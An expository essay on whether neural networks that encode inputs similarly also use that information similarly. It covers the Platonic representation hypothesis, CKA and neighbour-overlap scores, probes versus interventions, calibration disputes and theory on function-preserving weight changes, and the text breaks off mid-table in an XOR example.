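# Similar representations and similar use: what it shows when AI models encode the same information

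## The claim to be judged: having information and using it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes on data. The network computes many intermediate numbers between input and output, which researchers can record and compare across networks. Since the mid-2010s, they have often found that networks trained separately, on different data and for different purposes, tend to encode the same inputs in similar ways. This is called convergence.

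If a model trained to predict text and a model trained to label photographs encode dogs in similar ways, it seems to follow that they understand the same things about dogs. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) frames the research in roughly these terms, as a question of how far language models and vision models "have a shared understanding of dogs", then turns to measurements of their internal activity for an answer.

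Similar representations do not by themselves show similar use. A network can hold information that has no effect on its output, and two networks can compute unrelated things from the same information.

### Representations and how researchers compare them

A network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and turns it into a new list. The list a layer produces for an input is that layer's representation of the input. Mathematically, it is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. In a modern model, that means thousands of dimensions.

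The seventeenth entry in one model's list has no particular relation to the seventeenth entry in another's, and the lists may differ in length, so researchers compare relations between inputs instead. They might give both models the words dog, cat, wolf and jellyfish, and measure how close each pair of words is within each model. Both models will probably place dog near cat and far from jellyfish, but dog may be closer to cat in one and closer to wolf in the other. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described this to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities".

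If f(x) is a model's representation of input x, the closeness of two inputs is the inner product K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩. The full table of these values is the model's kernel. A similarity score measures how alike two models' representations of the same inputs are, and many scores do this by comparing kernels. A popular one, centred kernel alignment (CKA), runs from 0 to 1. Another counts how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both models.

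Convergence is surprising because most training objectives, the quantities that training improves, do not directly reward it. Under next-token prediction, the usual objective for language models, the model must assign a high probability to the word or word-piece that comes next in a text. Under a masked objective, it must fill in hidden words of a sentence or hidden patches of an image. Under a diffusion objective, common in image generators, it must remove random noise that was added to an image. All of these objectives score the output, so the representations inside the model can take any form that gets the output right.

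### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) gave the premise its best-known form in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that neural networks' representations are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality", whatever their training objective and whether they learn from text or images. Such a model represents how likely the events behind the data are to occur together. On this view, a photograph and its caption are two projections of one world, like shadows of the same objects in Plato's cave, so models trained on either kind of data should end up encoding what lies behind both. Among the 78 vision models they tested, those that solved more tasks resembled each other more, and better language models had representations closer to those of vision models. They offer three reasons for the convergence: fewer representations work for many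 tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. Their argument covers only systems optimised for many tasks, and the highest alignment they found between language and vision models was 0.16 on a scale that ends at 1. The size of the trend is disputed because it varies with the similarity score, as Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, both discuss.

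*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) breaks the hypothesis into three claims: that models share a common structure, that the shared structure is growing, and that it accurately represents the world. All three are about representations, and even if they are right, they don't establish what a model does with the structure. Yet it is easy to put the hypothesis in stronger terms. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), a study of systems that predict how a visual scene will change, restates it as the claim that similar representation spaces "reflect analogous statistical understandings of the underlying world".

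### Probes, readouts and interventions

Researchers usually find out what information a representation contains by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, from the representation. The model itself stays fixed during this training. The most common kind of probe is linear, which means it multiplies each entry of the representation by a weight and adds up the results. If a probe of a given kind succeeds, the property is decodable by that kind of probe.

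Researchers add the probe from outside the model, though. The model itself turns the representation into an output using all the layers that come after it, which are called the readout. The readout need not depend on what the probe found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of models, lists "the model uses P" among the conclusions that a successful probe for a property P does not justify.

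To find out what the readout depends on, a researcher has to intervene, which means deliberately changing the model's internal activity. The researcher can erase a piece of information from the representation, or replace it with the corresponding piece from a different input, then run the rest of the network and look at the output. The model counts as using the information if altering it changes the output in the way the information predicts.

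### A toy example

Suppose two small networks each receive two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. Both networks have the same hidden layer, which holds the pair (x₁, x₂). They differ only in the readout, which outputs x₁ in Network 1 and x₂ in Network 2.

The two networks' hidden layers produce the same list of numbers for every input, so their kernels match entry for entry and any sensible similarity measure gives its maximum score. A linear probe with weights (1, 0) reads x₁ from both networks without error, and one with weights (0, 1) does the same for x₂.

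The outputs, however, have zero correlation and match on half of all inputs, as expected by chance.

Both networks have x₂, but only Network 2 uses it. If we silence x₂ by setting it to 0 in both hidden layers, Network 1's output doesn't change, while Network 2 outputs 0 whatever the input. The difference is clearer if we instead swap in the value of x₂ from another input. Network 2 then gives the output that belongs to that other input, and Network 1's output still doesn't change.

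Stitching, which joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a small trained map, also fails to distinguish the two networks. When Network 1's hidden layer is connected to Network 2's readout, the combination outputs x₂ perfectly without any adjustment. A successful stitch shows what some readout could do with a representation, and authors often call this functional similarity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines two representations as functionally similar for a task when each contains all the information about the task that the other does. The paper adds that this does not require arbitrary readouts to give identical predictions. By this definition, the two hidden layers are functionally similar for every task one could set on x₁ and x₂. Other authors use "functional similarity" to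 mean similarity of outputs, and in that sense the two networks have none.

Networks produced by training do carry information they don't use, as Network 1 carries x₂ to its last layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total and passes the total on, so information can remain long after the last layer that used it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require.

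*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) provides a closer match to the toy. It studies vision transformers that count objects. These models divide an image into patches and keep a separate representation for each. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the patches showing objects, but swapping those representations for ones from another image no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, swaps changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count, so a model may use a representation even when probes of it give weak results.

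The toy example doesn't show how often this happens. A model trained on a huge range of text probably uses much of what it encodes for something, but experiments are needed to tell whether it uses a particular piece of information on a particular task.

### The ladder of claims

Several distinct claims lie between "these models have similar representations" and "these models understand the same things", and each needs its own kind of test.

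1. *Similar geometry.* The two models place the same inputs in similar relations to one another. A similarity score, computed on a stated set of inputs and compared with what unrelated representations would score, tests this.
2. *Same decodable information.* A probe of a stated kind can read the same property from both models. The kind matters, because a flexible probe may find in both models what a linear probe finds in only one. The test also needs a control, such as a probe trained on random labels, to rule out that the probe did the work by itself.
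3. *Information used.* Altering the information inside each model changes that model's output as the information predicts. This takes an intervention, and it takes one in each model, since a result in Network 2 says nothing about Network 1.
4. *Same use.* Both models use the information in the same computation, at a stated level of description. As Hu and colleagues point out, one intervention effect can fit several accounts of what a component does, so the test has to be one for which the rival accounts predict different results.
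5. *Same behaviour on new inputs.* The models go on giving matching outputs when the inputs differ from those of the earlier tests. Suppose x₁ and x₂ had happened to be equal on every input anyone tried. The toy networks would have given identical outputs throughout, and only an input on which the two numbers differ would have told them apart.
6. *Same understanding.* No single experiment settles this one, because it also needs an account of what understanding is and, as Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue, of what makes a representation about one thing and not another.

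The toy networks meet the first two claims in full and fail at the third.

Somebody arguing from convergence to understanding has to supply evidence in this order, but the order is not a chain of logical implication in either direction. A perfect CKA score guarantees that linear probes do equally well on both models, because the representations can then differ only by a rotation, a shift and a change of scale. But a score of 0.9 guarantees nothing about any particular property, because that property may be encoded in the part that differs. *Representation biases* (2025) raises the possibility that models converge mainly on the features that are easiest to learn, and that these dominate the representations whether or not they matter most to each system's computation.

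The later claims also do not require the earlier ones. Barez and colleagues distinguish strong universality, where models arrive at the same representations, from weak universality, where they arrive at the same algorithms but encode them differently. They find the weak version better supported. Two models could therefore use the same algorithm and still score low on representational similarity.

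Two papers from 2026 go beyond comparing geometry and reach opposite conclusions. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. Average CKA was 0.875 in the layers before the point where a probe could first tell whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after it. Probes trained to predict one model's correctness also predicted other models' correctness with 66% accuracy. Erasing the information those probes relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, depending on the procedure. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share this information without using it. Erasing information is the right kind of test for whether models use it, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate, so it is doubtful that the models shared much information about correctness.

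Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, looked instead at how changes to a representation affect the output. For each word, they estimated the direction that most raises the model's tendency to produce that word when added to the representation at a given layer. They fitted a rotation between two models on a subset of words and used it to map the directions for other words from one model to the other. A direction from "dog" to "elephant", taken from a language model trained only on text, made a second model answer "elephant" when asked what was in a photograph of a dog. Similar transfers worked in both directions between language models and image classifiers trained without text, so the result spans different training objectives.

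Murphy and Brostow infer that models converge in how they act on the world as well as in how they represent it. Their interventions show that the readouts of very different models respond to matching directions in matching ways, which no similarity score could establish. But a successful transfer doesn't show whether the models use the information in the same way, because it leaves open whether they rely on those directions without intervention and whether they take the same steps from there to the answer.

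## Reading a similarity score

The lowest claim on the ladder, that two models have similar geometry, usually rests on a single number. A CKA of 0.9 doesn't mean 90% agreement. The numbers x₁ and x₂ from the toy example are enough to build two representations that contain exactly the same information but score 0.78, and two that differ by a whole feature but score 0.99.

### Three scores

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, made CKA popular. To compute it, put one model's representations into a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each entry, and subtract each column's average. Do the same for the other model to get Y. The tables need the same number of rows but not of columns. Linear CKA is then

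CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. Up to a constant that cancels, YᵀX holds the covariance of every entry in one model with every entry in the other. The numerator also equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of the product of the two models' kernel values. So the score is high when the pairs of inputs with large inner products in one model also have large inner products in the other.

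CKA stays the same if you rotate a representation or rescale all of it by one factor, but it changes if you stretch one direction more than the others. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity. They prove that a score unaffected by any such stretching can't distinguish between any two representations with more dimensions than there are inputs, so it can't be used to compare wide layers.

Mutual nearest neighbours, or neighbour overlap, measures what fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours are the same in both models, averaged over all inputs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, measures the distance between every pair of inputs in each model and correlates the two sets of distances, often by rank.

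### Same information, lower score

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are again independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. One model holds (x₁, x₂) and another holds (x₁, 3·x₂). The variances are 1 and 1 in the first model and 1 and 9 in the second, and the covariances between matching entries are 1 and 3. The numerator is 1² + 3² = 10 and the denominator is √2 · √82 ≈ 12.8, so CKA is about 0.78, even though dividing the second model's second entry by 3 gives the first model's representation.

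Comparing (3·x₁, x₂) with 3·x₁ alone gives a numerator of 9² = 81, a denominator of √82 · 9, and a CKA of about 0.99. This time the second model doesn't encode x₂, so no readout can recover it from that model.

The score barely changes because x₁ has nine times the variance of x₂, and CKA squares the variances, so x₁ counts 81 times as much.

Something similar happens in real networks. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) took a layer's representation and deleted its principal components, the directions along which it varies, starting with those along which it varies least. They had to delete almost all the components before the CKA distance between the damaged representation and the original exceeded the average CKA distance between networks that differ only in their random starting point.

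Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, looked for a score above which synthetic data would reliably encode task information. They optimised the data to score high against brain recordings, then tested what decoders could read from it. The score at which a decoder recovered 90% of the task information differed widely between measures, even on the same recordings. For CKA, a score close to 1 did not guarantee that a decoder could recover this information.

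### What the score averages over

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA measures how well the best linear decoders of two systems agree, averaged over possible tasks. The best decoders are chosen with a penalty that keeps them small.

Their argument starts from a task, which is a list z of target values, one for each of M inputs. For the first system, choose the decoder weights w that maximise

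(1/M) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw

The first term rewards outputs that align with the targets, and the second is the penalty, whose form depends on the matrix G. We fit a decoder to Y in the same way and take the inner product of the two decoders' outputs. We then average this over tasks whose target values have equal variance and are uncorrelated across inputs, and normalise so that a system compared with itself scores 1. If the penalty depends only on the size of the weights, the result is exactly linear CKA.

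With that penalty, the weight on each entry is proportional to its covariance with the target. Suppose the target is αx₁ + βx₂. Up to a constant factor, the decoder for (x₁, x₂) then outputs αx₁ + βx₂, and the decoder for (x₁, 3·x₂) outputs αx₁ + 9βx₂, because the factor 3 enters once through the entry and once through its weight. Both outputs include x₂ and differ only in the size of its coefficient. Averaging over α and β gives 10/(√2 · √82), the same 0.78 as before.

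The decoders for (3·x₁, x₂) and 3·x₁ output 9αx₁ + βx₂ and 9αx₁, which are nearly the same for most tasks. But when the task is to report only x₂, the second decoder outputs zero.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that finds the directions in two representations that correlate best, fits the same scheme but penalizes large outputs instead of large weights, which cancels the stretching. The calculation then gives 1 when x₂ is only stretched and about 0.71 when it is missing. This ranking is more sensible, but CCA is one of the scores that break down on wide layers.

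The choice of tasks matters as much as the penalty. If target values are uncorrelated between inputs, the target for one photograph of a dog doesn't help predict the target for the next. Few tasks that people care about are like that. Someone interested in x₂ would do better to compute the agreement for that task alone, which the same formula allows. Harvey and colleagues are also careful about inferring behaviour from decoders. They ask what similar representations imply about the functions two systems perform, and answer, "Potentially, not very much."

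### Usable information

One can also ask directly how much a readout of a given kind could get from a representation. Almudévar and Ortega do so with usable information, a notion that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. Fix a family V of permitted readouts, such as all linear classifiers. Let H_V(Y | Z) be the lowest average loss that any of them reaches when it predicts a property Y from a representation Z, and H_V(Y | ∅) the lowest it reaches without Z. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the readout gave to the right answer. The usable information is the difference:

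I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z)

For linear classifiers, (x₁, x₂) and (x₁, 3·x₂) both hold one bit of usable information about x₂, since the weights can undo the stretching, but 3·x₁ holds none. A linear classifier gets zero bits from (x₁, x₂) about whether x₁ and x₂ are equal, while a small network with a hidden layer gets the full bit. So whether two representations are equivalent can depend on the family of readouts.

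Almudévar and Ortega then prove that if two representations hold identical information about the input, they support every task derived from it equally well. Call the input S and the representations Z₁ and Z₂. "Identical information" means that Z₂ adds nothing about S for somebody who already has Z₁, and the reverse:

I(S; Z₂ | Z₁) = 0 and I(S; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

The letter I without a subscript stands for ordinary mutual information, which puts no limit on the readout.

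Take any task whose right answer depends only on the input, so that Y = f(S). The first equation means that S and Z₂ are independent given Z₁. Since Y is a function of S, it must be independent of Z₂ given Z₁ as well, so I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) = 0. The second equation gives I(Y; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0 in the same way. Together these yield

P(Y | Z₁) = P(Y | Z₁, Z₂) = P(Y | Z₂)

An ideal predictor given only Z₁ therefore produces the same probabilities as one given only Z₂, for every input and every such task.

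The proof is short and correct, but the result depends heavily on the word "ideal". Any two networks that give each input a distinct representation satisfy the premise, because each representation then identifies the input completely. An untrained network can do this, and by the theorem it then supports the recognition of dogs as well as the best vision model does, provided there is a readout that can decode its representations.

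Almudévar and Ortega explicitly assume "perfect" readouts, which extract everything available from a representation. With such readouts, the predictions would match. A trained network has only one readout, trained for one objective. The theorem is about what could be read from a representation, so it holds even for the two toy networks, which have identical hidden layers but unrelated outputs.

They also prove a version for readouts limited to a family of functions V. It requires that functions in V can map each representation onto the other without loss, and that applying two functions from V in a row gives another function in V. If V is the set of linear maps, then anything a linear readout can get from one representation, some linear readout can get from the other. This premise is harder to meet, but the conclusion is more useful. It still shows only that such a readout exists, and the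 model's own readout may be different.

Linear CKA is a reasonable stand-in for this kind of overlap, at least in simple networks. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision models, none of them transformers. Among the plain feed-forward networks, CKA closely tracked how well rotating and rescaling one representation could reproduce the other (R² = 0.937), and RSA did nearly as well (0.912). Their reconstruction score is also a share of variance, so, like CKA, it can be high even when a low-variance feature is missing. For example, 3·x₁ reproduces 90% of the variance of (3·x₁, x₂) but nothing of x₂.

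### Baselines

Even a score that measures the right thing needs a reference point, because unrelated models don't score zero.

A similarity score can be compared with the score for a pair of untrained or randomised networks. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two copies of an image network, separately added random noise to every weight in each, and compared their first layers. CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original network and a version fine-tuned on other images. The randomised networks scored high because both were given the same images, and early layers mostly preserve which images are similar as raw pixels, whatever the weights are.

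Cui and colleagues correct for this by regressing the kernel of the raw inputs out of each model's kernel before comparing them. The random pair's score then drops to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, so the trained pair scores higher, as expected. The correction works only in the earlier layers. When they tried to tell trained pairs from random ones in the fourth of eight blocks of layers, they identified every trained pair with corrected CKA but at most 28% with plain CKA. From the fifth block on, they identified almost none with corrected CKA.

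The effect also appears beyond the first layer and in language models. Across 14 language models, Usama and Chang measured an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Neighbour overlap also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435. They conclude that much of the apparent convergence comes from the architecture. It is certainly wrong to present the 0.612 as a product of training, but similarity scores aren't additive, so we can't subtract one figure from the other. Untrained models may resemble each other because they all pass on the input with little change, and training may replace that with learned structure that the models share less completely.

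The choice of score matters here too. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares the middle layers of two language models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5. It also reports higher CKA before training than after, but neighbour overlap was three to six times higher after training. The neighbour overlap result comes from a single pair of models and contradicts what Usama and Chang found, so it is too early to call either score reliable.

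The other common reference keeps the trained models but breaks the link between their inputs. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) uses a simple form of it with models that each learned a single language. The models receive translations of the same sentences. The control randomly shuffles the rows of one model's table and leaves the other's in order, so that each sentence is paired with the translation of a different one.

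Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average shuffled score for linear CKA as √(PR₁ · PR₂)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and PR, the participation ratio, is the effective number of dimensions over which a representation spreads its variance. With 100 effective dimensions in each model and 1,001 inputs, CKA averages 0.1 even with no relationship between the representations. For neighbour overlap, the average is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours. This average doesn't depend on the models, and is 0.01 with ten neighbours and the same 1,001 inputs.

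A claim that models have converged needs comparisons with both shuffled inputs and untrained networks. Shuffling destroys every correspondence between the inputs, including the resemblance between raw images that inflated CKA scores in the randomised networks, so two untrained networks can easily score above the shuffled baseline.

### The calibration dispute

Chance scores that grow with model size are a particular problem for the Platonic representation hypothesis, because part of its evidence is that larger and better models look more alike. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić use shuffling to correct the scores. They shuffle the inputs many times and take a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. They then replace the observed score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), which keeps a perfect match at 1, and set negative results to 0.

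Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the best match. The more layers there are to compare, the better the best match will be by chance alone. Gröger, Wen and Brbić also correct for this by searching for the best match again within every shuffle.

The researchers applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with captions. Linear CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but find little evidence of convergence in the overall geometry.

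Shi and colleagues reply that taking the maximum over layers can produce this result by itself. A layer's chance level of CKA rises with its effective number of dimensions. The threshold for the maximum follows the pair of layers with the highest chance level, but the models may really match at a different pair. If the highest chance level rises faster across a family of models than the best score does, calibration turns a rising trend into a falling one without any change in the representations. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level is the same at every layer.

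The measurements are consistent with this. Calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family and from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ. In Pythia, where the raw score grew more than the threshold, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the calibrated trend kept the same sign in all four families they studied.

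This removes the main reason to think that overall geometry doesn't converge, but it is only weak evidence that it does. Two of the four families have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The results also depend heavily on preprocessing. When Shi and colleagues normalised the BLOOMZ representations differently, the trends at the middle layer reversed for both CKA and neighbour overlap. They leave open whether overall geometry converges, which seems right.

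In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that models converge on which inputs go together, near and far, and much less on the distances between them. They therefore reject the contrast between local and global. For each model, they connect all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest total length, then count the links that two models' trees share. This overlap also rises with capability after calibration, but the trend flattens when the lengths of the links must match as well. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats what neighbour overlap already measured.

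Neighbour overlap is thus the best-supported sign of convergence between vision and language models, but its size deserves as much attention as its trend. The highest value Huh and colleagues found was 0.16, which means that two models shared, on average, fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance.

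## How networks with similar representations can compute different things

The two toy networks, which have identical hidden layers and unrelated outputs, are a contrived case. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied how general this case is in *Not all solutions are created equal*. For a simple kind of network, they worked out every set of weights that solves a given task perfectly and what each set implies for the hidden layer.

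### Same output, different representation

Their network has two layers, both linear:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

The matrix W₁ turns the input x into the representation h = W₁x, and the readout W₂ turns h into the output ŷ. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the representation becomes Qh, but the output stays the same for every input because Q⁻¹ undoes Q. If we instead change only W₂, the output changes while the representation stays the same.

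Similarity scores can therefore be higher for two networks that compute different things than for two that compute the same thing. Suppose two networks output x₁ + x₂, with x₁ and x₂ as before. One represents the inputs as (x₁, 10·x₂), with readout weights 1 and 1/10. The other represents them as (10·x₁, x₂), with readout weights 1/10 and 1. Their CKA is only 0.02, even though their outputs are identical. The earlier toy networks had a CKA of 1, even though their outputs were uncorrelated.

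Inputs that the task doesn't need give the hidden layer even more freedom. W₁ can pass irrelevant information into it as long as W₂ cancels that information or doesn't use it. Braun and colleagues showed this with a network that learns where 16 items belong in a hierarchy (a pea is alive, a plant and a vegetable). They found weights that solve the task perfectly while the table of hidden activity, with a row for each unit and a column for each item, forms a picture of an elephant.

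They did something similar with a nonlinear network that had 1,024 hidden units and was trained to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image set. They adjusted its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 training images looked like a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted digit the same for every training image. This constraint is fairly loose, since the network's confidence and its predictions for new images could still change. But they could also scramble the kernel with changes that preserve the output exactly, such as adding hidden units whose readout weights are zero.

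In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) worked out how far these exact changes can shift similarity scores in networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. The range of scores a network can reach without changing its function grows with the number of hidden units, up to limits that don't depend on the function. If the inputs are few compared with their dimensions, as with a hundred photographs, the network's kernel can correlate almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any other kernel. For 100 images, 4,949 hidden units beyond the minimum are enough to do this.

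### Task-agnostic and task-specific solutions

These results concern which weights exist, and training might never find the strange ones. Braun and colleagues therefore divide the perfect solutions to a task into two kinds. In a task-agnostic solution, the kernel depends on which of the many possible matrices W₁ the network has, while in a task-specific solution, the training data determine the kernel completely.

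One way to get a task-specific solution is to take, from all the weights that solve the task, those that minimise

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X holds the training inputs, so that the first term is the total size of the hidden activity. All the networks that minimise this sum have the same kernel, and their representations differ only by a rotation or reflection. In the hierarchy task, items that are close in the hierarchy then have similar representations, which rules out the elephant. Minimising ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², the total size of the weights, also determines the kernel, but it is usually a different one.

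To see how this affects comparisons between networks, Braun and colleagues simulated random walks. Each network started at a perfect solution to a small regression task and took 100 random steps through other perfect solutions of the same kind, so its weights changed while its output on the training data stayed the same. At each step, they compared the hidden layers of pairs of networks, some computing the same function and others computing different ones.

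They first tested linear predictivity, a common way to compare models with brain recordings. It measures how well a linear map from one system's activity predicts the other's. Pairs of networks with the same function scored only slightly higher on average than pairs with different functions. Whether the networks were task-agnostic or task-specific mattered much more. Task-agnostic networks predicted other networks well whether or not they shared a function, because they carry more information about the input. Task-specific networks predicted task-agnostic ones poorly even when the function was the same.

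RSA had a different problem. The correlation between two networks' distances rose and fell unpredictably during the walk whenever either network was task-agnostic. The correlation stayed constant when both networks were task-specific, but it was imperfect if one minimised hidden activity and the other minimised weights, even though they computed the same function.

Braun and colleagues conclude that RSA reliably reflects function only when something forces the kernel to be unique. Even then, it can't distinguish networks whose outputs differ by a rotation or a change of sign. For example, a network trained to output x₁ has the same kernel as one trained to output −x₁.

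### Why trained networks may align after all

Real networks do often align, so something probably favours task-specific solutions. Braun and colleagues tested three candidates: low error on new data, robustness to input noise, and robustness to weight noise. Only robustness to weight noise requires a task-specific representation.

We can see why in a network with a single hidden unit, whose output is w₂w₁x. Suppose the task is to copy x, which is +1 or −1, so that w₂w₁ must equal 1. If we add noise ξ to the input, the error in the output is w₂w₁ξ = ξ, however the product is split between the two weights. If we instead add small independent noise to each weight, with variance s², the expected squared error is approximately

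s²(w₁² + w₂²)

The error is smallest when both weights have size 1, where it equals 2s². With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 1/10, the network computes the same function, but its error is 50 times as large.

Noise in the weights also penalises a network for holding information it doesn't use. Network 1 in the toy example holds x₂ but gives it a readout weight of 0. Any noise in that weight adds some of x₂ to the output, which wouldn't happen if the network didn't hold x₂.

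In the general theorems, the expected loss under input noise and the error on a second dataset depend only on the product W₂W₁, so the hidden representation can change without affecting either as long as that product stays the same. Under suitably scaled weight noise, the loss depends on ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², the sum that task-specific solutions minimise.

Braun and colleagues found the same pattern in nonlinear networks trained on MNIST. They took eight trained networks and rescaled, duplicated or added hidden units without changing the function each network computed. When they added noise to the weights, test error rose faster in the altered networks than in the originals. The difference was smaller for networks with duplicated units, because the noise partly averages out across the copies. When they added noise to the inputs instead, the alterations made no difference.

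They suggest that pressure towards robust weights, including from training methods that favour small weights, may explain why artificial and biological networks share representations. Ordinary training may supply such pressure by itself. Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights a little at a time using small random batches of data. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) approximate SGD as minimising the usual loss plus a small penalty on the size of its gradient. They study linear networks of any depth, placed between fixed matrices that stand in for the rest of a larger model. Almost none of the perfect solutions are aligned, but the penalty selects those that are, so every layer of one network matches every layer of the other, up to rotation and scale.

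The result holds even if the networks have different widths and depths, or receive the inputs in different forms, as long as an invertible matrix relates those forms. This difference in inputs is a simple model of one network learning from photographs and another from captions. However, both networks have to learn the same targets, and Ziyin and Chuang list at least six ways to break the result.

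*Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), the source of the original theorem, also proves that weight decay (the standard penalty on large weights) breaks the alignment. This seems to contradict what Braun and colleagues suggest about small weights, but I think their formulas explain the difference.

When training minimises the total size of the weights, the kernel depends on both the task and the statistics of the inputs, so two networks that receive the same data in different forms get different kernels. When training instead minimises hidden activity and readout weights, an invertible change to the inputs does not change the kernel.

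Theiss and colleagues extend part of this to nonlinear networks. Under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights again leaves a single kernel, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. They also question Huh and colleagues' argument that fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few. A network with enough spare units can solve even a hard task with many different representations, so difficulty can't explain convergence unless something in training limits which ones the network learns.

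These proofs cover linear networks and networks with one hidden layer, so it is unclear how much of the alignment between large models they explain. We also learn little from them about models with different training objectives. Robust weights give two networks the same kernel when they learn the same task from the same data. If one network predicts words and the other labels photographs, their targets must also share structure for their kernels to match, and the Platonic representation hypothesis was meant to establish that shared structure.

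### Easy features take up most of the variance

Even when trained networks align, the alignment may reflect only some of what they compute. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each feature had its own output, and the networks learned to report both perfectly on inputs not seen in training.

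*Representation biases* reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only around 5%. The network uses both features, however. When Lampinen and colleagues moved the representation along the direction for one feature, they could flip the network's answer for that feature on every input without affecting the other answer. Flipping the hard feature took a smaller shift than flipping the easy one, because its two values lie closer together.

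The imbalance arises partly because networks learn the easy feature first. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it. It disappeared only when the researchers also counted the variance explained by every pattern of the four inputs behind the hard feature, not just by whether their sum was odd. So part of the variance came from intermediate steps in computing the hard feature.

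This distorts comparisons between networks. A network trained on both features looks very similar under RSA to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. In another comparison, networks that each computed two hard features resembled one another less than they resembled networks that computed only easy ones. Someone using these scores to guess which networks do the same thing would choose the wrong pairs.

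The bias also appeared in transformers and image networks, though not always in favour of the easy feature. In some image networks, an object's shape accounted for most of the variance, even though the networks learned shape more slowly than colour. Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, sometimes slightly favoured the hard feature. These results suggest that a feature's share of the variance is a poor guide to how much it matters to the output.

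### Several representations of one function

Hard features also make networks look different because networks can compute them in more ways. The simplest example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. A network can compute it as "a or b, but not both", with one hidden unit for OR and one for AND. It can also use one unit for "only a" and another for "only b".

| a, b | XOR | OR, AND | only a, only b |
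|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

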